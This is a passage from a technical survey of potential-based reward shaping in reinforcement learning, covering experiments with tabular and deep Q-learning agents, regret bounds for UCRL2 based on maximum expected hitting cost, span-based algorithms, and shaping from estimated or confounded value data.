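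Under the step penalty, the matching shift was again the only one that led to the optimal policy, but across the five runs some agents learned very quickly and others never did. The cause was the limit of 250 steps on each attempt. Müller and Kudenko treated running out of time as a final state with potential zero, so a shift of −20 gave the agent an extra reward of about 20 wherever it was when time ran out. Some agents learned to go back there and wait. An agent that still counted the estimated value of its last position when time ran out would not receive this bonus.

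### Potentials that slow learning down

A potential that points away from the goal can trap an agent for a long time. One example is a corridor with a goal reward of 1 at the far end, γ = 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.1. The potential is 1 at the starting square and 0 everywhere else, and the agent's table starts at zero. This agent behaves like an unshaped agent whose entries start at 1 for the first square and 0 elsewhere. In the unshaped agent's table, stepping forward lowers the entry for that move from 1 to 0.9, while staying lowers the entry for staying by only half a per cent. After trying the forward move once, the agent therefore stays at the first square about 21 times before trying it again, and from the second square a step back looks attractive. Bringing the first square's value down to 0.05 by standing still takes about 600 steps.

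The size of the error matters as much as its direction. Matignon and colleagues gave their mouse starting values that rose towards the goal, although walls and dead ends made straight-line progress misleading. The largest bonus was only 0.001, compared with a goal reward of 1, but it was enough to break ties early on and make learning much faster. The dead ends did no lasting harm because the first real information about the goal outweighed the bonuses.

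Matignon and colleagues also tried giving the same sort of hint as a permanent reward, penalising the mouse at every step by the square of its distance from the goal. The mouse learned for a few trials and then got worse, because leaving a dead end meant moving away from the goal. They advised readers to be wary of reward shaping in general. But this penalty isn't a difference of potentials, and by Wiewiora's result, the starting values they recommended instead are equivalent to potential-based shaping.

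More recent tests show how differently two potentials can work for the same task. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) trained tabular agents to collect rewards on a grid without breaking a safety rule. A small automaton tracked how close the agent was to a violation, and the potentials depended on the automaton's state. One potential came from a planning calculation on the automaton, and the other measured the shortest path back to its initial state. Goodall and Belardinelli added the shaping term to the cost of breaking the rule.

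Their own algorithm learns safety and reward separately. With the planning potential, it became slightly unstable and settled on a suboptimal policy, while the path-length potential made learning steadier and led to the optimal policy. They also tried an algorithm that subtracts a weighted safety penalty from the reward. The planning potential made that algorithm collapse to a policy that was safe but earned no reward, while the path-length potential improved both safety and reward.

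These runs don't cleanly separate slow learning from a changed task, because the path-length potential is infinite in states that mark a violation, but the shaping theorem requires bounded potentials. The safety cost in Goodall and Belardinelli's algorithm also doesn't use ordinary discounting. The runs still give designers reason to doubt that using the shaping formula will be harmless.

### From tables to neural networks

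Wiewiora's proof relies on each update changing a single entry, which isn't how neural networks learn. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the equivalence holds for neural networks, and *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* calls its conditions unrealistically strict.

The equivalence still holds in one case, when the designer adds a fixed Φ(s) to the network's output. The shaped and unshaped agents then compute the same errors and adjust their weights in the same way. The equivalence fails if the designer instead trains the network in advance to produce Φ(s), because those starting values can disappear as it learns the task, as Lobel and colleagues warned, while a shaping reward keeps arriving on every step throughout training. Wiewiora also points out that any function of the state can serve as a potential, including one that the agent's own representation can't express.

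Müller and Kudenko tried their shift with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and receives 1 for every step until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves the track. The potential was higher the closer the pole was to vertical. Over ten training runs per setting, agents with b at or below zero learned faster and ended with better policies than agents without shaping, and the exact value of b within that range made little difference. With b above zero, performance stayed close to zero.

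The final step probably explains the failures. With γ = 0.99, a shift of b = 1 lowers every potential by 100 except at the end, where the potential must be zero. Dropping the pole therefore earns a one-off reward of about 100. Balancing it indefinitely is worth more, about 200, but the agent gets the reward for dropping it immediately and has to learn the value of balancing over many steps.

In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. The potential was the car's speed, which is an imperfect guide because the car must slow down to change direction. Only agents with b = 0 or b = 1 learned to solve the task reliably, and those with b = 1, the value that cancels the step penalty, found the best policies. The bonus for ending an attempt didn't trap the agents as it had on the grid, and results varied little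 across the ten runs.

These experiments test only the correction for the external reward. Müller and Kudenko didn't try adjusting b to match the untrained networks' Q-values, because a network's estimate for a state can change before the agent first visits that state. Those Q-values mostly lay between −1 and 1, and with γ = 0.99 the adjustment would have changed b by at most 0.01.

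## A two-state example: measuring difficulty by the cost of moving between states

For an agent with a table of Q-values, shaping has the same effect as changing the starting values, and bad starting values can keep the agent from ever finding the goal. Some algorithms don't depend on starting values because they calculate from their data how optimistic to be. Dai and Walter (2019) show in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* that shaping still affects the regret bound of one such algorithm, UCRL2. The bound depends on how much reward an agent has to give up to get from one state to another, and they prove that in a large class of tasks shaping can at most halve or double this amount. They report no learning curves.

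### Learning without discounting

Dai and Walter drop the discount factor and judge a policy by its average reward per step, ρ, over an unlimited run. The best achievable average is ρ*. The task never restarts, so an agent that ends up in a bad state has to find its own way out. Its regret after T steps is

Tρ* − (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1})

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010), which introduced UCRL2, measures the difficulty of a task by how long such a recovery can take. For each pair of states, there is a policy that gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average. The diameter D is the largest of these averages.

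The diameter depends only on the transitions, so two tasks with the same transitions have the same regret bound. Dai and Walter find it peculiar that this holds even if one of the tasks gives the maximum reward for every action, so that the agent can't lose any reward. The diameter also can't be used to tell whether one reward function is easier to learn from than another.

### How UCRL2 explores

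UCRL2 works in phases. At the start of each phase, it calculates the average reward of every action in every state and how often each next state followed. It then works out how wrong these estimates could be. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions in each state, t the current time step, N the number of times the agent has tried the action, and δ a small probability of failure that the designer chooses. UCRL2 treats an average reward between 0 and 1 as plausible if it is within

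√(7 log(2SAt/δ) / 2N)

of the observed average. It treats a set of transition probabilities as plausible if the absolute differences from the observed frequencies add up to no more than

√(14S log(2At/δ) / N)

Next, from the MDPs that fit within these margins, UCRL2 picks one that allows the highest average reward, to within a small error. It follows a near-optimal policy for that MDP until it has taken some action in some state as often during this phase as in all earlier phases together. Then it updates its estimates and starts a new phase.

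This is optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the chosen MDP is close to the real one, the policy is close to optimal and the agent loses little reward. If the chosen MDP is too favourable, following the policy produces data that narrow the margins and eventually rule that MDP out.

To find the most favourable MDP, UCRL2 calculates uᵢ(s), the most reward an agent could expect in i steps from state s if it could choose its actions and also, within the margins, the rewards and transition probabilities. All values start at u₀(s) = 0, and the algorithm repeats

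uᵢ₊₁(s) = the maximum over actions of [ the highest plausible reward + the highest plausible average of uᵢ(s′) ]

For the last term, it moves as much probability as the margin allows from the next states with the lowest uᵢ to the one with the highest. With a margin of 0.2, it can move a probability of 0.1. This can make an action look 2 units better than the data suggest if the values of uᵢ differ by up to 20 between states, but only 0.2 units better if they differ by up to 2. The spread of uᵢ, its highest value minus its lowest, therefore limits how far uncertainty about transitions can mislead the agent.

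### From travel time to travel cost

Jaksch and colleagues proved that the spread is at most D. Suppose uᵢ is high in state s′ and low in state s. An agent in s could first travel to s′ and then follow the best plan from there. The trip takes at most D steps on average, so the agent misses at most D steps of the plan, each worth at most 1. The value of s therefore can't be more than D below that of s′. (The argument requires the real MDP to be among the plausible ones, so that the route exists in the calculation. UCRL2's margins are wide enough to make this very likely.)

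This argument counts the trip as if the agent earned nothing on the way. Dai and Walter subtract what it does earn. If r_max is the highest possible reward, a step with reward r costs r_max − r, and the cost of a trip is

c(s, s′) = the smallest expected sum of r_max − r over the steps from s to s′

where the agent may use whichever policy makes the sum smallest. The maximum expected hitting cost, or MEHC, is the largest c(s, s′) over all pairs of states. ("Hitting" is the term in probability theory for reaching a state for the first time.) Repeating the argument with these costs gives

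uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(s′) − c(s, s′)

so the spread of uᵢ is at most the MEHC. No step costs more than r_max, so the MEHC is at most r_max × D, and it can be far smaller. If every action pays the maximum, it is zero.

The rest of the regret proof stays the same. An action the agent has tried N times has a transition margin proportional to √(S/N). Added up over T steps and all the actions in the task, these margins come to something of order S√(AT), ignoring logarithms, and multiplying by the spread limits the loss they can cause. With rewards between 0 and 1, Dai and Walter's theorem states that the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

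34 × max(1, MEHC) × S × √(A T log(T/δ))

from any starting state, with probability at least 1 − δ. The original bound has D in place of max(1, MEHC). Because the bound grows with the square root of T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The 1 in the maximum covers uncertainty about the rewards themselves, which remains even when travel costs nothing. UCRL2 doesn't need to know the MEHC for the bound to hold.

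The theorem also bounds sample complexity, the number of steps UCRL2 needs to bring the average loss per step below a margin m. The bound is on the order of MEHC² × S² × A / m², times a logarithmic factor, so halving the MEHC cuts it to about a quarter.

### The same average for every policy

Dai and Walter count two reward functions as equivalent if every policy has the same average reward under both. This is much stricter than requiring the same optimal policies, and it also rules out rescaling.

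Shaping produces equivalent rewards in this sense. Without discounting, it adds φ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′. Over T steps, the intermediate terms cancel as they do with discounting, leaving only φ(s_T) − φ(s₀). This difference is bounded because there are finitely many states, so dividing it by T gives a value that goes to zero as T grows. Shaping therefore leaves the average reward of every policy unchanged.

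The same cancellation makes regret comparable between the two reward functions. Both have the same ρ*, and the total rewards for a given sequence of states and actions differ by φ(s_T) − φ(s₀), so the regret for that sequence differs by at most the spread of the potential. If shaping lowers an agent's regret by more than this, the agent also has lower regret under the original reward.

### Two states, twenty steps apart

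Dai and Walter illustrate the MEHC with a task that has two states and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is. "Move" takes it to the other state with probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. Both actions give a reward of 1 − α in state 1 and 1 − β in state 2, and r_max is 1.

With the paper's values of α = 0.11, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the agent earns 0.89 per step in state 1 and 0.90 in state 2. The best policy is to move from state 1 and stay in state 2. Moving takes 20 attempts on average in either direction, so the diameter is 20. The expected cost is 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 for getting from state 1 to state 2 and 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 for getting back, so the MEHC is 2.2.

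In each state, both actions give the same immediate reward, so the agent can't tell from it which action is right. Dai and Walter shape the reward with a potential of zero in state 1 and (α − β)/2ε = 0.1 in state 2. A successful move to state 2 then adds 0.1 to the reward. One attempt in twenty succeeds, so each attempt adds 0.005 on average.

| State and action | Original mean reward | Shaped mean reward |
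|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| 1, move | 0.890 | 0.895 |
| 2, stay | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2, move | 0.900 | 0.895 |

After shaping, the better action gives the higher reward in both states. Each attempt to move costs 0.105 in either direction, so the expected cost of moving is 2.1 each way. Shaping lowers the MEHC from 2.2 to 2.1, a drop of 4.5 per cent, and the regret bound falls by the same proportion.

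Shaping helps more if the two trips start out with very different costs. Suppose β is 0.001, so the reward in state 2 is 0.999. The trip from state 1 to state 2 still costs 2.2, but the trip back costs only 0.02. The formula now gives state 2 a potential of 1.09, which makes both trips cost 1.11. The MEHC falls from 2.2 to 1.11, by almost half. Removing the potential from the shaped reward would almost double the MEHC.

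### Why the limit is two

Shaping changes the cost of a trip from s to s′ by φ(s) − φ(s′), whichever route the agent takes, and changes the cost of the return trip by the opposite amount, so the round-trip cost stays the same. The two versions of the example have round-trip costs of 4.2 and 2.22, and a potential can only change how each total is divided between the two legs.

Dai and Walter's proof applies this to the trip with the highest cost, which equals the MEHC. The trip back can't have a negative cost, so the round trip costs at least as much as the MEHC. Shaping doesn't change the round trip's cost, so at least one leg must still cost half the original MEHC or more. The new MEHC is the largest cost of any trip, so it is also at least half the original. The same argument applied from the shaped reward to the original shows that shaping can't more than double the MEHC.

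The theorem requires a finite MEHC and an optimal average reward below r_max. Together, these ensure that an agent taking the lowest-cost trip between any two states eventually reaches its destination. Otherwise, it could avoid the cost of a trip by never completing it, and the potential of the destination would never enter the sum.

If β is zero in the example, an agent in state 2 earns the maximum reward of 1 on every step, so it can put off returning to state 1 forever without losing any reward. By the definition, the trip back therefore has a cost of zero, whatever the potential. A potential of 2.2 in state 2 reduces the cost of the trip there to zero as well, so the MEHC falls from 2.2 to 0. With β = 0.001, no potential can lower it below 1.11. Changing one reward by a thousandth therefore removes the factor-of-two limit, which suggests that the limit depends heavily on how the MEHC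 counts return trips.

The remaining condition is that rewards stay between 0 and r_max after shaping, because UCRL2's margins rely on known limits. The first version of the example meets this condition, since a successful move gives a reward of 0.99 in one direction and 0.80 in the other. With β = 0.001 and a potential of 1.09, the mean rewards stay within the limits but the individual rewards don't. A successful move to state 2 gives 0.89 + 1.09 = 1.98, and a successful move back gives 0.999 − 1.09 = −0.091.

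A designer could avoid this by giving the average bonus for every attempt, whether or not it succeeds, but that requires knowing the transition probabilities, which the agent is supposed to learn. Alternatively, the designer could raise r_max to 1.98. Every step's reward would then be further below the maximum, and the expected cost of each trip would be about 20.7, more than nine times the original MEHC. If the designer gives the bonus only for successful moves and keeps r_max at 1, the potential of state 2 can't exceed 0.11, and the MEHC falls only to 2.09.

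Dai and Walter acknowledge that a potential chosen without knowledge of the task may break the reward limits, and that this makes their results hard to apply to shaping in practice. They still recommend writing the reward to express the task and adding extra knowledge through a potential.

### What a smaller bound is worth

A smaller upper bound on regret doesn't prove that the regret is smaller. Both reward functions might lead to the same regret, far below either bound, and in the two-state task the bounds are very loose. With the original values, the worse state gives a reward of 0.89 and the optimal average is 0.90, so the agent can't lose more than 0.01 per step on average. Its regret after a million steps is therefore at most 10,000, while the bound for an MEHC of 2.2, with δ = 0.05, is about 870,000.

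The bound takes about 12 billion steps to drop below what the worst possible agent would lose, or about 11 billion with shaping. With β = 0.001, it takes about 80 million steps before shaping and 19 million after, if the shaped rewards stay within their limits. These numbers show only when the theorem becomes informative about this task, not how long UCRL2 takes to learn it.

Part of the looseness comes from UCRL2 and its analysis. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that, for any algorithm, some task with diameter D causes an expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT). Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019) reached this rate, up to logarithmic factors, in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*. Their algorithm, UCRL-V, adjusts its margins to the variance of the data, and its regret bound grows with the square root of the diameter. If the MEHC could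 replace the diameter in this bound too, halving the MEHC would lower the bound by 29 per cent instead of 50.

The MEHC doesn't improve on the diameter in every task. Jaksch and colleagues' worst case is built around two states, one where every step gives a reward of 0 and another where every step gives 1. Each step spent in the first state has a cost of 1, so the cost of moving to the second equals the number of steps it takes.

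The MEHC can also rank reward functions strangely. If we double the potential of state 2 to 2.18 in the two-state task with β = 0.001, ignoring the limits on individual rewards, moving from state 1 gives a reward of 0.999 on average and staying gives 0.89. In state 2, staying gives 0.999 and moving gives 0.89. An agent that always took the action with the higher immediate reward would behave optimally, yet the MEHC is as high as it was without shaping.

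| Potential of state 2 | Cost from 1 to 2 | Cost from 2 to 1 | MEHC | Immediate advantage of the better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.02 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.0545 |
| 2.18 | 0.02 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.1090 |

In the last row, the high-cost trip is from the good state to the bad one, and an agent that knows the task would never choose to make it. The MEHC still includes this trip because the proof must bound the difference in value between any two states in both directions.

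Dai and Walter didn't run an experiment to test whether UCRL2 learns faster with the middle potential than with the largest one. Dai repeated the analysis in the 2022 thesis, but the experiments there concern other questions, such as estimating the value of a fixed policy and reducing the number of resets.

### Measures that shaping can change further

The spread of uᵢ can be much smaller than the MEHC. As UCRL2's estimates become accurate, the spread approaches the optimal bias span. This span is how much more total reward optimal play earns from the best starting state than from the worst, after subtracting the average reward. In the three rows of the table, the span is 2.18, 1.09 and 0. Shaping can therefore reduce the span to zero, and the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply to algorithms whose regret depends on the span.

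In 2019, Dai and Walter could reply that such algorithms needed an upper limit on the span in advance, while UCRL2 did not. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) removes this objection with a practical algorithm that needs no prior knowledge of the task and whose regret grows with √(span × SAT), up to logarithmic factors.

A small span may not help much early on if the agent doesn't know that it is small. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) compares two tasks. The first has a large span B, and the agent can collect high rewards only after a long delay. The second has a span of only ½. An agent without prior knowledge has to explore long enough to do well in the first task, and the same exploration causes a regret of at least order B in the second. The paper proves that, in general, not knowing the span leads to an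 initial regret of order span² × SA. So a designer who uses a potential to reduce the span may also need to give the agent an upper limit on it.

The span is also not enough to bound sample complexity. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) proves that no agent learning from continuous interaction can guarantee a near-optimal policy within a number of steps polynomial in the span. Its algorithm needs on the order of SAD²/m² steps for a margin of m, so the guarantee still depends on travel time. The MEHC always lies between the span and r_max × D, but it is unclear how it fits into this newer theory.

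Another refinement of the diameter applies to tasks where a small automaton, called a reward machine, tracks the agent's progress and determines its rewards. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) defines a separate diameter for each state of such a task. Each of these can leave out some of the automaton's states and so be smaller than the ordinary diameter. Unlike the MEHC, they count only steps and ignore the reward the agent earns on the way.

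### Learners that explore at random

Dai and Walter acknowledge that the factor-of-two limit might disappoint people who use shaping, but say the limit most directly concerns algorithms whose regret scales with the MEHC. They add that shaping might matter more for other learners, such as Sarsa with ε-greedy exploration.

For Q-learning that starts from a table of zeros, the difference in difficulty can be exponential, as it is between the goal reward and the discounted step penalty. UCRL2 avoids this problem because its margins make it optimistic about untried actions under either reward. The factor-of-two limit therefore applies to a learner that explores well without help from the reward.

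Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) reach a different conclusion for ε-greedy exploration in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. They study tasks that end after a fixed number of steps and define a measure called the myopic exploration gap. It compares the agent's current estimate of the best policy with a better policy that random exploration is likely to reveal. The gap is the improvement in return divided by √c, where c is large if the exploring agent rarely visits states and actions that either policy visits often. The number of episodes the agent needs grows with 1/gap².

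For tabular tasks, the gap depends only on policies' returns and how often they visit each state and action. Shaping with a potential that is zero at the start and end changes neither, so it has no effect on the gap. Dann and colleagues attribute the gains from shaping seen in practice to optimistic or pessimistic starting values, in line with Wiewiora's equivalence. This doesn't settle Dai and Walter's conjecture about Sarsa, because Dann and colleagues analyse an algorithm that refits its Q-values to all past data before each episode, while Sarsa adjusts its existing values after each step.

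Two reward functions that agree only on the optimal policy can differ enormously in how hard they are to learn from. Dann and colleagues compare three reward functions for a grid in which the agent has 13 steps, just enough to reach the goal by the shortest route. The first gives 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. The second also gives 1/26 for each "breadcrumb" the agent reaches along the shortest route. In the third, the breadcrumbs lead to the wrong corner. All three have the same optimal policy.

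With four actions and an exploration probability of 0.1, 1/gap² can be as high as 2.7 × 10²¹ when only the goal gives a reward. Breadcrumbs at every second step along the right route reduce this maximum to about a million. When the breadcrumbs lead the wrong way, the agent first learns to collect them all, and after that the gap is as small as without breadcrumbs.

Breadcrumbs can help or harm this much because, unlike a potential, they change the returns of the policies the agent tries before it finds the best one. If training stops early, the misleading breadcrumbs leave the agent in the wrong corner, with a policy that scores well on the reward it learned from but never reaches the goal.

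## Using an estimate of the optimal values as a hint

When the potential equals the optimal values, the best action in every state gives an average shaped reward of 0 and any worse action gives less. An agent can then act optimally by looking only one step ahead. Exact optimal values would make learning unnecessary, but rough estimates are easier to get. How much an estimate helps depends on its accuracy and on what the agent knows about that accuracy.

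### The normal form

In *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers*, Mustafin, Pakharev and colleagues (2024) call a task normal if all its optimal values are zero. They convert a discounted task to this form by adjusting one state at a time. To raise the value of state s by δ under every policy, they add δ(1 − γp) to the reward of each action in s, where p is the probability that the action leads back to s. They also subtract δγp from the reward of each action in the other states, where p is the probability that the action leads to s. This is potential-based shaping with a potential of −δ in s, except that the agent receives the average shaping reward for an action regardless of the next state.

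The adjustment doesn't change any action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state under the same policy. Policy iteration, a standard way to solve a task whose transitions and rewards are known, calculates the values of the current policy, switches to the action with the highest advantage in each state, and repeats. Mustafin and colleagues show that it therefore takes exactly as many rounds on the normal form as on the original task. But someone who knew that the task was normal could skip the calculation and pick an action with a reward of 0 in every state, so how hard the task is to solve depends on what the solver knows about its rewards.

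Mustafin and colleagues' reward-balancing algorithms approach the normal form in rounds, because reaching it in one step requires the optimal values. They start by subtracting the highest reward from all rewards, so that none is positive. In each round, the version called Safe Reward Balancing adjusts every state by the amount that would raise the reward of one of its actions to 0 and leave the rest at or below 0, if the other states didn't change. Adjusting the other states lowers some rewards again, so the algorithm needs further rounds. It stops when every state has an action with a reward above −ε(1 − γ). A policy that takes these actions has a value above −ε, and no policy can have a value above 0, so this policy is within ε of optimal.

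For example, suppose a corridor of three squares leads to a goal. On each square the agent can go forward or wait, every step gives a reward of −1, and γ = 0.9. The table shows the rewards after each round for going forward and for waiting.

| Round | One step from the goal | Two steps away | Three steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 and −1 | −1 and −1 | −1 and −1 |
| 1 | 0 and −0.9 | −0.9 and −0.9 | −0.9 and −0.9 |
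| 2 | 0 and −0.9 | 0 and −0.81 | −0.81 and −0.81 |
| 3 | 0 and −0.9 | 0 and −0.81 | 0 and −0.729 |

Each round settles one more square, working back from the goal. The total adjustments for the three squares are 1, 1.9 and 2.71, the negatives of their optimal values. The algorithm has therefore calculated the optimal values while finding the normal form. If no action can lead back to its own state, the algorithm is equivalent to value iteration, which calculates optimal values directly.

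The same holds when the transition probabilities are unknown and the algorithm has to sample from a simulator. It needs on the order of m/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples to get within ε of optimal, ignoring logarithmic factors, where m is the number of state-action pairs. The best Q-learning bound that Mustafin and colleagues cite is of the same order, though their own bound has smaller constants and their algorithm has no learning rate to tune. Finding a perfect potential from scratch therefore takes about as much work as learning the task.

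### A perfect potential for the two-state task

Dai and Walter's two-state task has no discounting, so the optimal bias replaces the optimal value. The bias of a state is the total reward that optimal play earns from there, after subtracting the optimal average reward for each step. In state 2, the best action is to stay, which earns the optimal average of 0.90, so the bias is 0. In state 1, the agent needs 20 attempts on average to leave and gets 0.89 for each, which is 0.01 below the optimal average, so the bias is −0.2. The optimal bias span, the difference between the two, is therefore 0.2.

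Giving state 2 a potential of 0.2 removes this difference. One move in twenty succeeds, so the potential adds 0.01 to the average reward for moving from state 1 and subtracts 0.01 from the average reward for moving from state 2. In both states, the average reward is now 0.90 for the right action and 0.89 for the wrong one, which is the normal form with 0.90 added to every reward.

The span is now zero, but the maximum expected hitting cost (MEHC) is back at 2.2, because the trip from state 2 to state 1 now has the highest expected cost. The reward with the full potential of 0.2 is therefore the easiest to learn from according to the span, but the reward with half that potential is the easiest according to the MEHC.

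As with the larger potentials for β = 0.001, adding the full potential to individual transitions pushes rewards above the limit of 1. A successful move to state 2 gives a reward of 0.89 + 0.2 = 1.09, and raising the limit to 1.09 would bring the MEHC to 4.0.

Adding the potential to individual transitions also delays the information. Until a move from state 1 succeeds, the agent gets 0.89 whether it moves or stays, as it did without shaping. Even after 19 attempts, the average reward for moving has a typical error of 0.01, which is as large as the gap, and about 38 per cent of agents have had no success. If the designer could give the average bonus of 0.01 for every attempt, one try of each action would be enough to reveal the gap, provided the rewards didn't vary for other reasons.

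### Algorithms whose regret depends on the span

The span measures how much reward an agent loses while it recovers from a bad state, whereas the diameter counts only the steps, as *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out. The paper's algorithm, SCAL, takes an upper limit c on the span from the designer and doesn't let the values it plans with spread further than that. Its regret over T steps is at most on the order of

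min(D, c) × √(ΓSAT)

where D is the diameter and Γ is the largest number of states that any one action can lead to. In the two-state task, the diameter is 20, so a designer who knows that the span is at most 1 can lower the bound by a factor of 20. A good potential would allow a smaller c, but only if the designer knows how good the potential is.

Algorithms that don't need such a limit can match the best possible long-run rate, but their guarantees may take a very long time to reach it. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* calculates that the algorithm in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* needs about span¹⁰ × S⁴⁰ × A²⁰ steps. With two states, two actions and a span of 1, that is 2⁶⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁸. The newer paper's algorithm without prior knowledge reduces this to about span² × S³ × A, which is 16 for the same task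 before constants and logarithms. If the designer supplies the span, the algorithm needs only span × S³ × A. Knowing the span therefore helps more when the span is large, so a potential that shrinks the span also makes knowing it less important.

In *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, Zurek and Chen (2025) show that an agent with a simulator doesn't need to be given the span. They assume that the agent can sample any action in any state and already knows the reward function. Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best average reward using on the order of SA(span + 1)/ε² samples. It doesn't estimate the span either, because even a rough estimate can in general take far more samples than solving the task. It solves discounted versions of the task with several discount factors and keeps the policy with the best guaranteed result.

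Because of the 1 in this bound, a perfect potential helps less when the original span is small. In the two-state task, span + 1 falls from 1.2 to 1, a drop of 17 per cent. If the reward in state 2 is 0.999 instead of 0.90, span + 1 falls from 3.18 to 1, a drop of more than two-thirds. These figures ignore the limits on rewards after shaping. Even the lower bound of 1 overstates the difficulty for an agent that knows the span is zero, because such an agent could take the action with the highest known reward in each state without drawing any samples.

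Designers can also give the algorithm more than a single number. The algorithm in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* accepts a description of the possible bias values and plans only with values that fit it. A designer could put the same knowledge into a potential, but this method leaves the reward unchanged.

### An estimate with a known margin of error

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, work out how much an imperfect estimate can save. In their setting, the agent plays episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. The designer supplies an estimate Ṽ(s) of each state's optimal value and a factor β of at least 1, such that

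V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

in every state, where V* is the optimal value. If the estimate for a state is 4 and β is 1.5, for example, the state is worth at most 6.

The method builds on UCBVI, an existing algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities from data and plans with them. To encourage exploration, UCBVI adds a bonus to the reward of each action, which shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. The bonus has to be large enough to cover any error in the estimated value of the next states. Without other knowledge, these values could be as high as H, so the bonus is roughly H/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action.

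Their version, UCBVI-Shaped, scales the bonus by βṼ instead of H, so actions that lead to low-value states get smaller bonuses. It also clips each state's value at βṼ(s) while planning. Gupta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the values the algorithm plans with still never fall below the true optimal values, so the agent won't dismiss the best action because of bad luck.

Clipping can save the agent from exploring large parts of a task. Suppose the agent is at a fork where the right branch is worth 10, and the first state on the left has an estimate of 4. If β is 1.5, the left branch can't be worth more than 6, so the agent stops trying it once it has learned where the left action leads. It can skip all the states beyond that point, however many there are, provided there is no other way to reach them. If β is 3, the limit rises to 12, and the agent may have to explore the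 branch to rule it out.

Gupta and colleagues count the states that remain after this pruning as the effective state space. An action drops out if its limit is below the state's optimal value by at least some margin Δ, and so does every state that the agent can reach only through such actions. The agent tries each of these actions at most on the order of (β × Ṽmax/Δ)² times, where Ṽmax is the highest estimate. Over T episodes, the main term of the regret bound is

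H × βṼmax × √(S′AT)

where S′ is the size of the effective state space, again ignoring logarithms. A further term covers the cost of discovering which actions to drop. It grows only with the logarithm of T, but becomes larger as Δ shrinks, and the bound holds for whichever Δ gives the smallest total.

The corresponding bound for UCBVI has H² in place of H × βṼmax and the full number of states in place of S′. Because the main term grows with the square root of the number of states, ruling out half of them lowers it by only 29 per cent, and ruling out 99 per cent lowers it by a factor of ten. Replacing H² can matter more. If no policy can earn more than 1 in an episode of 100 steps, an estimate with a maximum of 1 and β = 1.5 replaces a factor of 10,000 with 150. Most of that saving comes from knowing that total rewards are small, which a designer could tell the agent without estimating the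 value of any particular state.

Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm in small mazes where moves always succeed and only the goal gives a reward. They made the estimates by multiplying each state's true optimal value by a random factor whose range depends on β. When β was 1.5 or 1.9, the agent with both clipping and the scaled bonus generally had the lowest regret. Clipping alone usually came second, ahead of the scaled bonus alone and the original UCBVI.

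The gains were largest in a maze where the agent started between two corridors and the goal was at the end of one of them. The original algorithm explored both, while UCBVI-Shaped soon abandoned the wrong one. In a single corridor, where there was only one way to go, the estimates helped much less. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.5 made little difference, but very large values of β slowed learning, especially in the corridors. In an open grid, the agent had more routes to the goal, and worse estimates slowed learning less.

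The designer doesn't have to know β exactly. Gupta and colleagues also ran the algorithm with several candidate values and a selection method that gradually favoured the values that led to more reward. This worked about as well as supplying the right β, though the results got worse as the true β increased. But all these estimates started from the correct values, and their errors were independent from state to state. The experiments don't cover the case where a designer misunderstands the task and overrates a whole region.

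Although the paper is about reward shaping, UCBVI-Shaped never changes the task's reward function. The estimate affects only the exploration bonus and the planning. The results therefore show how much easier learning can be with knowledge of the optimal values, but not that one reward function is easier to learn from than another.

### Estimates from other agents' data

An estimate of the optimal values can come from records of other agents performing the task, but these records are misleading if those agents could see something that the learner can't. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, by Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, gives the example of a robot learning to walk along a hallway with small and big steps. The agents it learns from can sense which step would keep them balanced at each moment, but the robot can't. Their choices therefore depend on a factor that is hidden from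 the robot and also affects the outcome, which statisticians call confounding.

The table shows the values of two states near the start of the hallway. The first demonstrator always takes the step that restores its balance, and the second always takes the wrong one.

| Source of the values | Unstable | Stable | Shaping reward for becoming stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| True optimal values for the learner | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
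| Competent demonstrator's data | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Incompetent demonstrator's data | −23 | −42 | −19 |
| Li, Zhang and Bareinboim's upper bounds | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

Potentials from the competent demonstrator's data give the robot no incentive to become stable, and those from the incompetent demonstrator's data penalise it heavily for doing so. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the records can't show what would have happened if the demonstrators had ignored the hidden factor.

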